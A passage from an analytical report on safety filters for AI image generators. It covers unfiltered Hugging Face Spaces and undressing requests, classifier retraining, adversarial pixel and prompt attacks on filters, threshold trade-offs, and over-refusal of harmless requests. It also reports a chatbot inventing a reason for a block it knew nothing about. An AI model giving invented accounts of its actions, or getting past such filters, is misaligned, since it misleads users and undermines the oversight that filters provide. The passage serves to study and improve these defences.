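The operators of ChatGPT and Grok can add a filter, but anyone who runs an open-weight model, one with downloadable weights, can leave the filter out. In *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined how often this happens on Hugging Face. The company hosts both models and "Spaces", small web apps that let people use a model in their browser.

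On 25 June 2026, the researchers collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 generative tasks. They then used a language model to analyze the source code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% had code that checked the output, and none checked the prompts or uploaded images. The few that checked outputs typically used Stable Diffusion's old filter for sexual content. The language model may have misread some of the code, and this method can't detect filters inside external services that a Space calls. Even so, the true share would have to be many times higher for filters to be common.

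The researchers also tested the models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces. They gave nine models an AI-generated picture of a person and an undisguised request to undress the person. Seven complied. Two days after the report appeared, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) published a letter questioning what Hugging Face was doing to prevent such abuse. The letter describes the seven as Spaces, but Bouchaud and Semenzin describe prompting the models themselves. Their test therefore shows what the models will do, and their code review shows that most of these Spaces have no classifier or other filter to stop them.

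Bouchaud and Semenzin set up their own image-editing Spaces and recorded the requests for a week to see what people ask for. The Spaces never made an image and always returned an error message. People submitted 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. A vision-language model sorted these requests into types, and the researchers checked part of its work by hand. The numbers in the last column are calculated from the published percentages.

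| Type of request | Published share | Approximate number |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 |
| Undressing or sexualising the person in the picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |
| Involving a recognisable person | 3.6% of all requests | 39 |

Women were the targets of 95% of the requests to undress or sexualise someone. Very few requests involved recognisable people, so a filter that protected only celebrities would have missed nearly all of the abuse. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other people were real rather than AI-generated.

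Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a lower bound for such Spaces because they didn't advertise theirs as sexual. That isn't certain, because users who received an error may have reworded their requests, and each new version would count as another request. They deliberately recorded no accounts or internet addresses, so they can't say how many people were involved. The figure also shouldn't be applied to services such as ChatGPT, because people whose requests those services refuse may go to Hugging Face instead, which would raise the share there.

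The common objection that filters mostly block harmless content is weaker when such a high share of requests is abusive. A filter that missed 10% of abusive requests and blocked 5% of harmless ones would have stopped about 590 of the 655 requests to undress or sexualise someone, and about 21 of the other 426. About 97% of its blocks would have been correct, compared with one in 550 in the earlier example of ordinary traffic.

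Hugging Face could install such a filter even if the developers of Spaces don't. Bouchaud argues that the company could check both prompts and outputs, according to IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children*. Hugging Face's content policy already prohibits sexual images made without consent, but the means of enforcing that rule is missing.

But the host loses control once someone downloads the weights and runs the model on their own computer. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) examined thousands of downloadable model variants on the repositories Hugging Face and Civitai to study how accessible deepfake generators have become. A repository can remove a variant, but not the copies people already have. A licence like FLUX.2-dev's can't force those people to run a filter, and they can sometimes train away even the safeguards in the weights.

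### What external filters can still do

External filters are still useful where an operator controls the route between the user and the generator, partly because the operator can change them quickly. xAI took eleven days to block the requests on @Grok, which the Privacy Commissioner of Canada rightly called too slow given how many images people were making. But the changes xAI listed were blocks, usage limits and refined classifiers, none of which require a new image model. If a filter takes its policy as text, the operator would only have to add a rule about revealing clothing, though someone still has to notice the problem and decide what the rule should be.

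External filters also work with any generator. Hugging Face could use one image filter for thousands of Spaces, while building the same restriction into the generators would mean retraining each model separately. Hugging Face would still have to test the filter on different models, since miss rates vary between generators.

A host can also test apps instead of checking every image. An August 2026 update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) described a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space, an app hosted on Hugging Face, can produce intimate images of people without their consent. The researchers ran it and found Spaces that could. The host can require every public Space to refuse such edits, so it doesn't have to judge consent for each image. It would have to repeat the tests, though, because developers can change a Space after it passes.

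The third advantage is that a filter can leave a record. An operator that stores each request with the filter's score and verdict can later search for abuse that the filter let through. X and xAI searched past prompts and images for violations after the first reports about Grok, and X suspended accounts with repeated or serious violations. A generator that silently draws a milder picture may leave no sign that anyone asked for a forbidden one.

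A record's usefulness depends on what the operator keeps and how it labels that data. When the Canadian commissioner asked how many harmful deepfakes of adults and children Grok had made, X could report that it had removed 126 posts after complaints from Canadian users. xAI said it had no reliable way to produce such a count for the standalone app. The companies have since promised the commissioner quarterly reports with statistics on how well their safeguards work.

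## Retraining classifiers on the cases they missed

An operator that keeps records of what its classifier passed can retrain the classifier on the unsafe images it missed. The operator finds these images through user reports, outside testers and searches of old output, and people label them under the current policy. The developer adds harmless images that closely resemble the missed ones, retrains the classifier on both sets and the older examples, and tests it on images from a different source. Retraining often greatly improves results on images like those in the training set, but usually helps much less on others.

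### Why the harmless examples matter

Adding only the missed images to the training data would push the filter towards blocking more of everything. The simple classifier described earlier adds a constant to every image's score, and the slope of the loss with respect to that constant is *p* − *y*. For an unsafe image, *y* is 1, so the slope is negative and training raises the constant, which also raises the score of every harmless image.

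Random harmless images do little to prevent this. If the filter gives a missed image a 0.3 probability of being unsafe, the slope is −0.7. A landscape with a probability of 0.01 has a slope of 0.01, so it would take 70 landscapes to balance one miss. A harmless image that the filter can't tell from the miss has a probability of 0.3 and a slope of 0.3, so two or three would be enough.

Matched pictures also help the classifier learn which details matter. Suppose the training data pairs a bloody photograph with a harmless one that is identical except for the blood. Once the classifier gives both a 0.5 probability of being unsafe, their effects on the weight for "photograph" cancel out, and only the weight for "blood" keeps growing. The safe sentences in Latent Guard's training data did the same for prompts. *OVERT* (2025) also pairs harmless prompts with related unsafe ones, but it does so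 to measure excessive refusals.

Pairs of real pictures that differ in only one detail are rare, so *SafetyPairs* (Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues, 2025) used an image editor to make such pairs from unsafe images in the LlavaGuard dataset. GPT-4o wrote instructions for removing the unsafe detail, then answered yes-or-no questions about the edited image to check that nothing else had changed. About 72% of the edits failed this check, and people rejected 23% of the rest, so about 22% were usable. This process produced 1,510 pairs.

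All eight general models that Helbling and colleagues tested were less accurate on these pairs than on LlavaGuard's own images, by 0.2 to 5.0 percentage points. The most common error was to call both pictures in a pair safe. The researchers also trained small classifiers on 2 to 32 examples per class, and adding the edited pictures improved the classifiers' results. But the test images came from LlavaGuard too, so the improvement may not carry over to images from other sources.

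A classifier trained on edited pairs could also learn to treat traces of AI editing as a sign of safety, because an editing model produced the safe picture in each pair but not the unsafe one. That would be a serious flaw in a filter for generated images. Developers could reduce the risk by also editing the unsafe pictures in ways that leave them unsafe.

### How PerspectiveVision was trained

Qu and colleagues built PerspectiveVision to address the classifier weaknesses they had found with UnsafeBench. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA on a random four-fifths of that dataset.

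Retraining all of LLaVA's weights would have taken much more computing power, so they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A layer of the model multiplies its input by a large grid of weights, *W*. LoRA leaves *W* unchanged, trains two narrow grids, *A* and *B*, and adds their product:

new weights = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *A* and *B* are eight numbers wide, they contain 65,536 between them, or 0.4% as many.

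Each training example gave the model an image and a list of forbidden categories. Qu and colleagues made two examples from every unsafe image. In the first, the list included the category that the image violated, along with one to ten others in random order, and the correct answer was "unsafe". In the second, the list had only categories that the image didn't violate, so the correct answer was "safe". As with LlavaGuard's policy exceptions, the model had to use the list to get both right.

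Label flipping can introduce errors, because the annotators recorded only the main category for each image. They might have labelled a bloody fight violent but not shocking, and a flipped example that forbids only shocking content would then teach the model to classify the fight as safe. Qu and colleagues write that they excluded such cases, but they don't explain how they found them. Their tests always used the full list of eleven categories, so the results don't show whether PerspectiveVision follows a shorter list.

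### Similar scores at home, different scores elsewhere

Qu and colleagues compared PerspectiveVision with two methods that use less compute and leave CLIP's weights unchanged. One trains eleven small classifiers on CLIP's features. The researchers call this linear probing, but each classifier has three layers. The other adjusts a pair of text embeddings for each category, as Q16's developers did. The table gives F1 scores and, for comparison, includes GPT-4V, which the researchers did not train on UnsafeBench.

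| Test images | Small classifiers on CLIP | Adjusted text embeddings | PerspectiveVision | GPT-4V |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| UnsafeBench, held out | 0.859 | 0.687 | 0.844 | 0.717 |
| SMID | 0.365 | 0.623 | 0.557 | 0.532 |
| MultiHeaded's dataset | 0.654 | 0.500 | 0.675 | 0.577 |
| NudeNet's dataset | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 | 0.991 |
| Self-harm | 0.801 | 0.971 | 0.948 | 0.924 |
| Violent behaviour | 0.740 | 0.931 | 0.908 | 0.921 |
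| Outside average, as published | 0.752 | 0.802 | 0.836 | 0.830 |
| Outside average, recalculated | 0.703 | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.789 |

The small classifiers did slightly better than PerspectiveVision on the held-out UnsafeBench images. But that comparison doesn't test generalisation, because Qu and colleagues split the dataset at random. All the images came from 158 search terms in two collections, so each search supplied an average of about 26 training images and six test images. The same three people labelled them all. If one search mostly returned dark, grainy pictures, a classifier that relied on darkness would do as well on the test images as on the training images.

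The five outside datasets have different sources and labels, so such accidental cues are less likely to help. PerspectiveVision's published average on these datasets was 0.836, compared with 0.752 for the small classifiers. The published averages don't match the plain means of the five scores, but PerspectiveVision leads by about 0.1 either way. A company choosing a method by held-out score would have picked the one that did worst on the outside datasets.

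This lead doesn't come from the training method alone, since LLaVA is a much larger model than CLIP. PerspectiveVision beat GPT-4V by 0.127 on the held-out images, but by only 0.026 on the recalculated average across the outside datasets. Qu and colleagues did not report LLaVA's results on the outside datasets before training, so it isn't clear how much retraining improved it there.

The averages also hide PerspectiveVision's weak results on SMID and MultiHeaded's dataset. Its mean score on these two is 0.616, compared with 0.844 on UnsafeBench. Some of the apparent errors on SMID may be differences in policy, because SMID's labels come from moral ratings rather than the eleven categories.

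The other three datasets seem to contain only unsafe images, so a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect F1 score on them. Precision is always 100% on such a dataset, which makes it possible to calculate recall:

recall = F1 / (2 − F1)

By this formula, PerspectiveVision missed about 3% of the sexual images, 10% of the self-harm images and 17% of the violent ones, compared with 9%, 33% and 41% for the small classifiers. We can't tell from these datasets whether false blocks increased.

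### Training against deliberate changes

PerspectiveVision was also much harder to mislead with tiny pixel changes. Its average robust accuracy was 0.952 on UnsafeBench's test images and 0.912 on MultiHeaded's dataset, while LLaVA without this training scored 0.725 on web images and 0.666 on generated ones. These averages include results for random noise, which raise them only slightly. Under the most damaging of the three changes designed to mislead classifiers, PerspectiveVision kept 92.6% of its correct verdicts on UnsafeBench and 88.4% on MultiHeaded's dataset.

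Qu and colleagues tested PerspectiveVision with only the same four kinds of small change as in their earlier tests. They didn't train it on altered images, so its resistance is a side effect of other training, and there is no particular reason to expect it to extend to larger or different changes. The methods they used search for a damaging change by following the slope of the loss. If the search fails, there may be no such change, or the slope may have led in an unhelpful direction and another method could still succeed.

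Adversarial training addresses pixel changes directly. At each step, the training program looks for the small change, *δ*, that increases the loss most, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered image:

minimise the average of [ max over |*δ*| ≤ *ε* of loss(*x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

Here *x* is the image and *ε* is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) tested how well image encoders trained to resist such changes detect sexual images. It allowed changes of up to 8/255, about three times as large as those in UnsafeBench. NSFW_Detector classified none of the altered images correctly. A robust version of DINO, another image encoder, was about as accurate as the ordinary version on unaltered images and much more accurate on altered ones. But repainting a photograph in oils changes many pixels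 by far more than 8/255, so this kind of training doesn't guarantee resistance to a change of style.

*SafeGuider* (2025) detects adversarial prompts using an embedding that the generator's text encoder computes at the end of the prompt. It reports that at most 5.48% of adversarial prompts succeeded, including kinds absent from its training data. In the tests for a competing method, *PromptSafe* (2025), SafeGuider's unsafe rate averaged 8.33%. Because the tests differ, the higher figure doesn't disprove the lower one, but it is a reason not to expect 5.48% on other prompts.

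### Building training data from errors

A developer can look for misses before users find them. As described earlier, Google generated training images from descriptions on which an older classifier and a larger model disagreed. *ShieldGemma 2* reports the precision and recall needed to calculate how these images changed both misses and false alarms.

| Policy | Miss rate, without | Miss rate, with | False-block rate, without | False-block rate, with |
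|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dangerous content | 9.1% | 8.1% | 16% | 9% |
| Violence and gore | 10.4% | 9.6% | 13% | 10% |
| Sexually explicit | 8.6% | 10.3% | 10% | 8% |

The main benefit of the added images was fewer false blocks. For sexual content, the filter blocked fewer harmless images but missed more unsafe ones, so its F1 score barely changed. Each policy had only about 500 test images, all synthetic. Google also tested the finished model on UnsafeBench images that it had relabelled under its own policies, where the false-block rate was 4.1% for violence and 11.3% for dangerous content. It published no such results for the version without the added images, so it is unclear whether they helped on outside data.

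In *SafeVision*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) retrained their model over several rounds. After each round, GPT-4o examined the model's errors on validation images and updated the policy if an error involved content that the policy didn't define. Four vision-language models, including SafeVision, then voted on whether each training image belonged in its category, and the researchers dropped images with low scores. Most of the improvement came in the first two rounds.

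The voting removes wrong labels, but it can also remove the images the model most needs to learn from. SafeVision's share of the vote grew with the square root of the round number. If it started at 0.3, it would reach 0.6 by the fourth round, more than the other three models combined. The vote could then remove an unsafe image that SafeVision still classified as safe. A later stage partly makes up for this by training the model on its remaining validation errors.

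SafeVision was more accurate than GPT-4o by about 9 and 16 percentage points on the researchers' own two datasets (92.0% versus 83.4%, and 91.3% versus 75.8%). On UnsafeBench, which other researchers created, its lead was about one point (71.4% versus 70.3%).

Much larger datasets haven't solved this problem. For *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained filters on 1.5 million examples built from about 747,000 web and generated images, without using other benchmarks' training data. Their 8-billion-parameter model had the best overall average in their tests, but its F1 scores on two outside image sets were only 0.684 and 0.717. The second set was from LlavaGuard, whose own model scored 0.756 on it after training on fewer than 5,000 examples.

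Part of the reason may be that Wang and colleagues kept an image's label only if GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o agreed on it, which probably removed many borderline images. Going from half the training data to all of it also brought smaller gains than earlier increases, so collecting more of the same kind of data is unlikely to close the rest of the gap.

### When retraining only moves the errors

Piao and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that retraining can move errors rather than remove them. They compared two ways of training on the same data. QwenGuard is a version of LlavaGuard built on a Qwen model, and its developers trained it to reproduce the correct answers in LlavaGuard's training set. Piao and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, rewarding correct verdicts.

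They tested both on LlavaGuard's test set, UnsafeBench and their own SafeEditBench. SafeEditBench contains unsafe images and edited safe versions of them, which people labelled under five policies. The most permissive policy allowed every image, so anything a filter blocked under it was a false block. The first three columns give overall scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | LlavaGuard's test set | UnsafeBench | SafeEditBench | False blocks, permissive policy |
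|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL, no safety training | 0.571 | 0.417 | 0.487 | 53% |
| QwenGuard | 0.846 | 0.436 | 0.328 | 84% |
| Reinforcement learning, same data | 0.718 | 0.624 | 0.456 | 56% |
| Reinforcement learning, edited pairs | not reported | not reported | 0.494 | 46% |

QwenGuard scored far higher than the untrained model on images like those it had trained on, but barely higher on UnsafeBench. It also blocked 84% of the images that the permissive policy allowed, so it had largely learned one policy and kept applying it after the policy changed. Reinforcement learning produced a smaller improvement on LlavaGuard's images but a much larger one on UnsafeBench, with few additional false blocks. This suggests the training method can matter as much as the examples.

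Training on edited pairs reduced false blocks further, but raised the SafeEditBench score only slightly above the untrained model's. The test has only about 120 images, and the researchers used the same editing method for the training and test pairs, so a model that recognised traces of editing would have had an advantage in both.

Piao and colleagues' full method, which first teaches the model to describe unsafe images, reached a still higher F1 score on UnsafeBench, 0.722. Most of the gain came from the descriptions. Training on ordinary captions raised the score from 0.417 to 0.532, and adding the unsafe details those captions omitted raised it to 0.670, before any reinforcement learning. A model that has learned to recognise what a picture shows can apply that knowledge under more than one policy.

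Retraining therefore works best when the developer has many examples of the problem and trains the model to tell them from similar harmless images under different policies. It is less useful when the policy left out the missed images' category, since a filter that reads its policy as text may only need a new rule. Xu and colleagues report that SafeVision, given a policy and four written examples, did about as well as general models on eight categories it hadn't trained on.

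Retraining that improves a classifier overall can still make it worse on some categories. With Piao and colleagues' full method, the F1 score for sexual images rose from 0.355 to 0.890, but the score for self-harm stayed at about 0.55. The final stage of reinforcement learning raised the overall score but lowered the score for illegal activity from 0.729 to 0.620. Before replacing a filter, an operator should compare the old and new versions on each category, using images from outside sources, including harmless ones.

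## Setting thresholds, adding other safeguards and watching for misses

Even a well-trained classifier makes errors, and its threshold determines how many are misses and how many are false blocks. An operator can limit the damage with safeguards that don't depend on the same classifier. To find out how many misses remain, the operator has to check images that users have already received.

### What a stricter threshold costs

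Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 violate its policy and 999,000 are harmless. The operator can choose between two thresholds for the same filter.

| | Stricter threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recall | 96% | 90% |
| False-block rate | 1% | 0.2% |
| Violating requests that pass | 40 | 100 |
| Harmless requests stopped | 9,990 | 1,998 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 9% | 31% |

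The stricter threshold blocks 60 more violations a day but also 7,992 more harmless requests, or about 133 for each extra violation. It is the better choice only if the operator considers a miss at least 133 times as harmful as a false block. The ratio is this high because there are 999 harmless requests for every violating one, so a 0.8-point rise in the false-block rate affects far more requests than a six-point rise in recall.

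If the classifier's score were a reliable probability, *p*, the operator could calculate the threshold directly. Blocking is worthwhile when:

*p* × (harm of a miss) > (1 − *p*) × (harm of a false block)

If a miss is 133 times as harmful as a false block, the operator should block any request whose probability of being unsafe is above 1/134, or about 0.7%.

Scores usually need converting before they are compared with a threshold, because unsafe examples are much more common in training data than in live traffic. If half the training examples were unsafe, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that an example from that set is unsafe. In traffic with one violation per 999 harmless requests, the same score means odds of only 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. A threshold of 0.7% in live traffic therefore corresponds to a score of about 0.88. This conversion works only if live requests resemble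 the training examples, so setting the threshold using a labelled sample of recent traffic is safer.

### Different thresholds for different categories

The harm of a miss varies greatly between categories. If an operator considers missing a sexual image of a child 10,000 times as harmful as a false block, it should block any image with at least about a 0.01% probability of being one. If it considers missing a gory cartoon 20 times as harmful as a false block, the threshold should be about 5%.

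OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes a deliberately cautious classifier setting. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o's image generator in March 2025, it didn't let users edit realistic pictures of children. To enforce this, it used a classifier that sorted uploads into pictures with a realistic child, a realistic adult or neither, and tuned it to label borderline cases as children. On nearly 4,000 test images, the classifier had 97% recall for children but only 80% precision. It missed about 33 of the 1,113 pictures of children and wrongly labelled about 270 other pictures as showing a child.

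That trade-off is reasonable when a miss could lead to a sexualised picture of a real child and a false block means an adult loses one edit. It would be harder to justify for cartoon violence.

Categories also differ in how many false blocks it takes to catch one more violation. Suppose two categories are equally harmful, but catching one more violation takes 133 false blocks in the first and 20 in the second. If the operator loosens the first threshold enough to miss six more violations, it stops blocking 798 harmless requests. If it then tightens the second enough to catch 12 more violations, it blocks 240 more harmless requests. Overall, it has six fewer misses and 558 fewer false blocks. The operator couldn't make this trade with a single threshold for both categories.

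An operator can also vary its settings by user. For example, OpenAI applies extra restrictions on self-harm and extremist content to users it believes are under 18.

### The trade-off in GPT-4o's image generator

Adding another layer of checks has much the same effect as lowering a threshold. OpenAI tested GPT-4o's image generator first with only its prompt and image filters, then with the chat model also able to refuse requests. The tests used prompts from outside testers, model-written prompts, and prompts meant to reflect real use. The table shows the share of outcomes that were safe and the share of permitted requests the system fulfilled.

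| Source of prompts | Safe, filters only | Safe, with refusals | Fulfilled, filters only | Fulfilled, with refusals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Outside testers | 95.5% | 97.1% | 94.1% | 85.6% |
| Model-written | 96.9% | 97.5% | 89.9% | 83.0% |
| Realistic scenarios | 92.9% | 93.2% | 99.6% | 99.3% |

On the testers' prompts, refusals reduced unsafe outcomes from 4.5% to 2.9%. But the share of permitted requests that the system turned down rose from 5.9% to 14.4%. Many of these prompts came from people trying to get around the safeguards, so even the permitted ones may have looked unusually suspicious.

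The trade-off was much smaller on the realistic prompts, where each score changed by only 0.3 percentage points. But harmless requests are far more common than violations in live traffic. If these changes applied to the invented service, it would refuse three more violations a day and about 3,000 more harmless requests. (This assumes that the safety score covers only violating requests, which OpenAI doesn't specify.) That is about 1,000 more harmless requests refused for each extra violation stopped, compared with 133 for the stricter threshold.

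The effect of refusals on permitted requests also varied by subject. On 364 erotic-content prompts from people, the share of permitted requests fulfilled fell by 2.8 points with refusals, compared with 8.5 points across all subjects. An operator might therefore keep refusals for sexual content and relax them elsewhere. But the evidence that refusals improve safety on sexual content is weak, because the safety score rose by only 0.8 points, or about three of the 364 prompts.

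### How users experience false blocks

A false-block rate counts every wrongly blocked request equally, but some people lose much more than one picture. In *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 130 Reddit posts and 3,839 comments about moderation in six tools that generate text or images. Users said the tools usually blocked plainly malicious requests, which some welcomed, but they also described blocks on harmless requests for five of the six tools.

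One person asked for a portrait and found that the word "headshot" was forbidden, apparently because it can also mean a shooting. Another asked for pencil sketches of foxes, and the filter blocked one of the four pictures. People writing horror or fantasy, or making romantic art, complained that the tools applied the same rules to fiction as to everything else.

The explanations often made matters worse. Some users received only a general notice that they had violated the policy. Others asked the chatbot what they had done wrong and got an invented reason, because an external filter had blocked the picture and the chatbot had no information about why. One user received so many warnings that they became afraid to try new ideas and stopped using the tool. Another waited five months to recover a suspended account.

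We can't estimate from these accounts how common false blocks are. Gao and colleagues found the posts by searching for words such as "censor", "ban" and "appeal", which people use mostly when something has gone wrong. The posts also date from October 2024 or earlier, before the current generation of filters. But they show that the harm of a false block depends on what happens next. If the user gets a clear reason and a quick way to appeal, the operator can justify a stricter threshold than if each block counts towards a ban.

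Gao and colleagues examined the policies of 14 tools and found that only five had a clear appeals process short of legal action. Most of those processes covered suspended accounts rather than blocked images. Without appeals for blocked images, operators also lose useful data, since a successful appeal identifies a harmless example that the classifier got wrong.

### Generators that make a safer picture

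Other safeguards work inside the generator. Developers can train the generator to turn a forbidden request into an acceptable picture, as OpenAI did for thinking mode. Thinking mode made far fewer unsafe images, although its unsafe-shown rate hardly changed. This training also makes mistakes on harmless requests less serious, because the user gets a slightly altered picture instead of a refusal.

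*PromptSafe* describes a way to get a similar result without changing the generator's weights. The method adds a "soft prompt", a trained embedding that doesn't correspond to any words, in front of the user's prompt. The researchers first had GPT-4o rewrite unsafe prompts as safe ones with a similar meaning. They kept 572 pairs in which the two prompts were similar enough and an automatic checker judged that the picture from the rewritten prompt was safe.

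The generator makes a picture by starting with random noise and repeatedly predicting which part of it to remove. Training adjusts the soft prompt so that, when it precedes an unsafe prompt, the generator's prediction moves towards the one for the safe rewrite and away from the one for the original:

loss = max(0, *d*(safe) − *d*(unsafe) + *M*)

Here *d* is the squared distance from each of those two predictions, and *M* is the target gap between the two distances, as in PolicyShiftGuard's pair loss. Another part of the loss penalises changes the soft prompt makes to what the generator does with a safe prompt.

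The researchers compared their method with others on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early model. The table gives the share of images that an automatic checker classified as unsafe. The average also includes violent and disturbing content.

| Method | Sexual | Political | Average of four categories |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No added safeguard | 72.6% | 32.8% | 38.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, retrained on filtered data | 48.8% | 36.3% | 34.3% |
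| SafeGen (changes the weights) | 2.5% | 32.3% | 13.4% |
| UCE (changes the weights) | 13.9% | 17.4% | 11.1% |
| PromptGuard (soft prompt) | 2.0% | 11.0% | 6.2% |
| PromptSafe (soft prompt) | 2.0% | 4.5% | 2.4% |

SafeGen nearly eliminated sexual images but had almost no effect on political ones, so safeguards inside a generator can have gaps in coverage, as filters do. PromptSafe had the lowest average share of unsafe images, 2.4%, and added no measurable time per image. Its percentages are consistent with a test of about 200 images per category, so 2.4% would be 19 unsafe images out of about 800.

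The comparison somewhat favours PromptSafe, because the checker that graded the images had also helped select PromptSafe's training pairs. The soft prompt could have learned to avoid only the unsafe content the checker recognises. People would have to grade the images to rule this out.

PromptSafe also depends partly on classifying prompts. To avoid altering harmless pictures, it uses a small network to score how harmful each prompt seems and multiplies the soft prompt by that score. If a harmful prompt with unfamiliar wording scores only 0.1, PromptSafe applies the soft prompt at a tenth of its full strength. The researchers trained this network to tell unsafe prompts from photo captions, which are unlike many ordinary image requests. They report good results on kinds of harm absent from the training data, but an operator should test the network on its own users' prompts.

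### Human review

Human reviewers can judge context that a classifier handles badly, but they can't review everything. At the invented service's stricter threshold, they would have to check 10,950 requests a day to review every one that was blocked.

Reviewing only the uncertain cases makes better use of reviewers' time. The operator could block everything above the looser threshold, pass everything below the stricter one and send the rest to reviewers. They would check 8,052 requests a day, 60 of them violations. At 30 seconds each, this would take about 67 hours a day, or between eight and nine eight-hour shifts.

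If reviewers made no mistakes, the service would have 40 misses, as with the stricter threshold, and 1,998 false blocks, as with the looser one. The professional raters in Adversarial Nibbler gave the expected answer on about 92% of the check images. At that accuracy, reviewers would pass about five of the 60 violations and block about 640 harmless requests, bringing the totals to about 45 misses and 2,640 false blocks. That is about five more misses than the stricter threshold alone would give, but far fewer false blocks. Reviewers might do worse than this, because fewer than 1% of the cases they saw would be violations and it is hard to stay alert for something so rare.

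Human review also adds a delay, and most users expect a picture within seconds. It is therefore more practical for appeals, reported images and pictures that a user wants to publish than for every uncertain request. Gao and colleagues examined the policies of 14 tools and found human review mentioned in only five.

### Repeated attempts, reports and takedowns

People who want a forbidden picture often keep trying, but a filter that judges each request separately can't use that pattern to identify them. Suppose a filter stops half of a user's disguised requests. After ten attempts, there is about a 95% chance that it has blocked the user at least three times. A rule that suspends accounts after three blocks would catch most such users, though by the third block they would have received an average of three unsafe pictures.

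The same rule can punish innocent people if the filter often blocks harmless requests. At a false-block rate of 1%, a harmless user who makes 100 requests has about an 8% chance of at least three blocks. At 0.2%, the chance is about 0.1%. These figures assume that false blocks are independent, but they probably cluster in practice, because someone illustrating a horror story will have trouble with the same words repeatedly. Having a person review the account's history after several blocks would be fairer than suspending the account automatically.

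A match with a known unsafe image is much more reliable than a classifier's prediction about a new image, so it can justify faster action. OpenAI compares uploads with known child-abuse images, using a tool from the child-safety organisation Thorn. After one confirmed match, it rejects the upload, reports it to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and bans the account.

User reports can reveal images that the filters missed. They work best for accidents, such as a frightening picture produced by a child's harmless request. Someone who deliberately made an abusive picture in private has no reason to report it, and the person it shows may not know it exists. A low number of reports is therefore weak evidence of a low miss rate. Only five of the 14 tools explained how to report harmful output in general, although six had a process for copyright complaints.

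After someone reports an image, the operator can remove it, store its digital fingerprint to block copies and add it to the classifier's training data, but can't remove copies on other websites. People can also report child-abuse material to hotlines, and INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) puts the number of hotlines in its international network at 58.

### Estimating misses in live traffic

Misses are so rare in live traffic that measuring them takes a very large random sample of displayed pictures. At the stricter threshold, the invented service passes 989,050 requests a day, 40 of them violations. If each request produces one picture, about one in 25,000 displayed pictures is unsafe.

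If a share *p* of the pictures is unsafe, the chance of finding none in a sample of *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a simple approximation:

*n* ≈ 3 / *p*

The operator would therefore need to check about 75,000 pictures for a 95% chance of finding at least one miss. By the same formula, if graders examine 10,000 pictures and find no misses, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000, which for this service would mean almost 300 unsafe pictures a day.

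Estimating the rate precisely takes a much larger sample, because the margin of error depends on how many misses the graders find. At 95% confidence, the margin is about 1.96/√*k* of the estimate, where *k* is the number of misses.

| Aim | Misses needed | Pictures to sample |
|---|---:|---:|
| 95% chance of finding at least one miss | – | 75,000 |
| Estimate within about 50% | 15 | 380,000 |
| Estimate within about 20% | 96 | 2.4 million |

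An operator could spread the largest sample over three months, at about 27,000 pictures a day, but then it might learn of a new problem too late. A model can do most of the initial grading. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless pictures, it would wrongly flag about 375 in a sample of 75,000, and people could check all of those. But the model will also overlook some of the unsafe pictures that the classifier missed. If tests show that it catches 80% of them, the operator can estimate the total by dividing the number of confirmed misses by 0.8.

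The operator should use a different developer's model as the grader, rather than another version of the filter, so that the two are less likely to miss the same pictures. People should also grade some pictures that neither model flagged.

The operator can find more misses by checking pictures that scored just below the threshold. Suppose the 20,000 highest-scoring pictures that passed contain 30 of the 40 misses. If graders examine a random half of those pictures, they will find about 15 misses and can double that to estimate the total of 30. A simple random sample of 10,000 from all the passed pictures would contain fewer than one miss on average.

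However, the remaining ten misses would be among the 969,050 pictures with low scores, which the filter confidently labelled safe. Such confident errors are typical with unfamiliar styles and subjects. A second sample of 10,000 from this group would probably contain no misses, but as before, the true number could be almost 300. Checking only the pictures just below the threshold would therefore tell the operator mostly about errors it already understands.

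Two filters can also provide a rough estimate of what both missed. After people remove the false alarms, the operator calculates:

total unsafe ≈ (caught by A × caught by B) / caught by both

For OpenAI's April 2026 Images 2.0 counts, the formula gives 598 × 529 / 469, or about 675 unsafe images. At least one filter caught 658, which leaves an estimated 17 that both missed. OpenAI's grader found 27. The formula assumes that the filters' errors are independent, so its estimate is too low when the filters tend to miss the same images, and is better treated as a minimum.

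Live samples show how common misses are now, but they contain few examples of what a determined user might try next. The operator therefore also needs people to write new prompts, preferably people from different countries and outside the company, and should repeat the exercise whenever it changes the generator. An operator using a separate set of prompts for each version would need about 4,700 prompts per set to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the unsafe-shown rate from 1% to 0.5%. Testing both versions on the same prompts can reduce this number if their results tend to agree.

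OpenAI's realistic scenarios for GPT-4o fall between these two methods. The company chose the scenarios to represent production use but drew them from its safety categories, so the 7.1% rate of unsafe outcomes with filters alone is not an estimate of how often ordinary users saw unsafe pictures.

Without measurements like these, an operator can easily assume that its safeguards work just because they exist. Vergnolle found that X, in one of its risk reports, called child-abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still rated the risk of it spreading on the network as low, on the grounds that X had the necessary controls.

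### What the EU ban requires of safeguards

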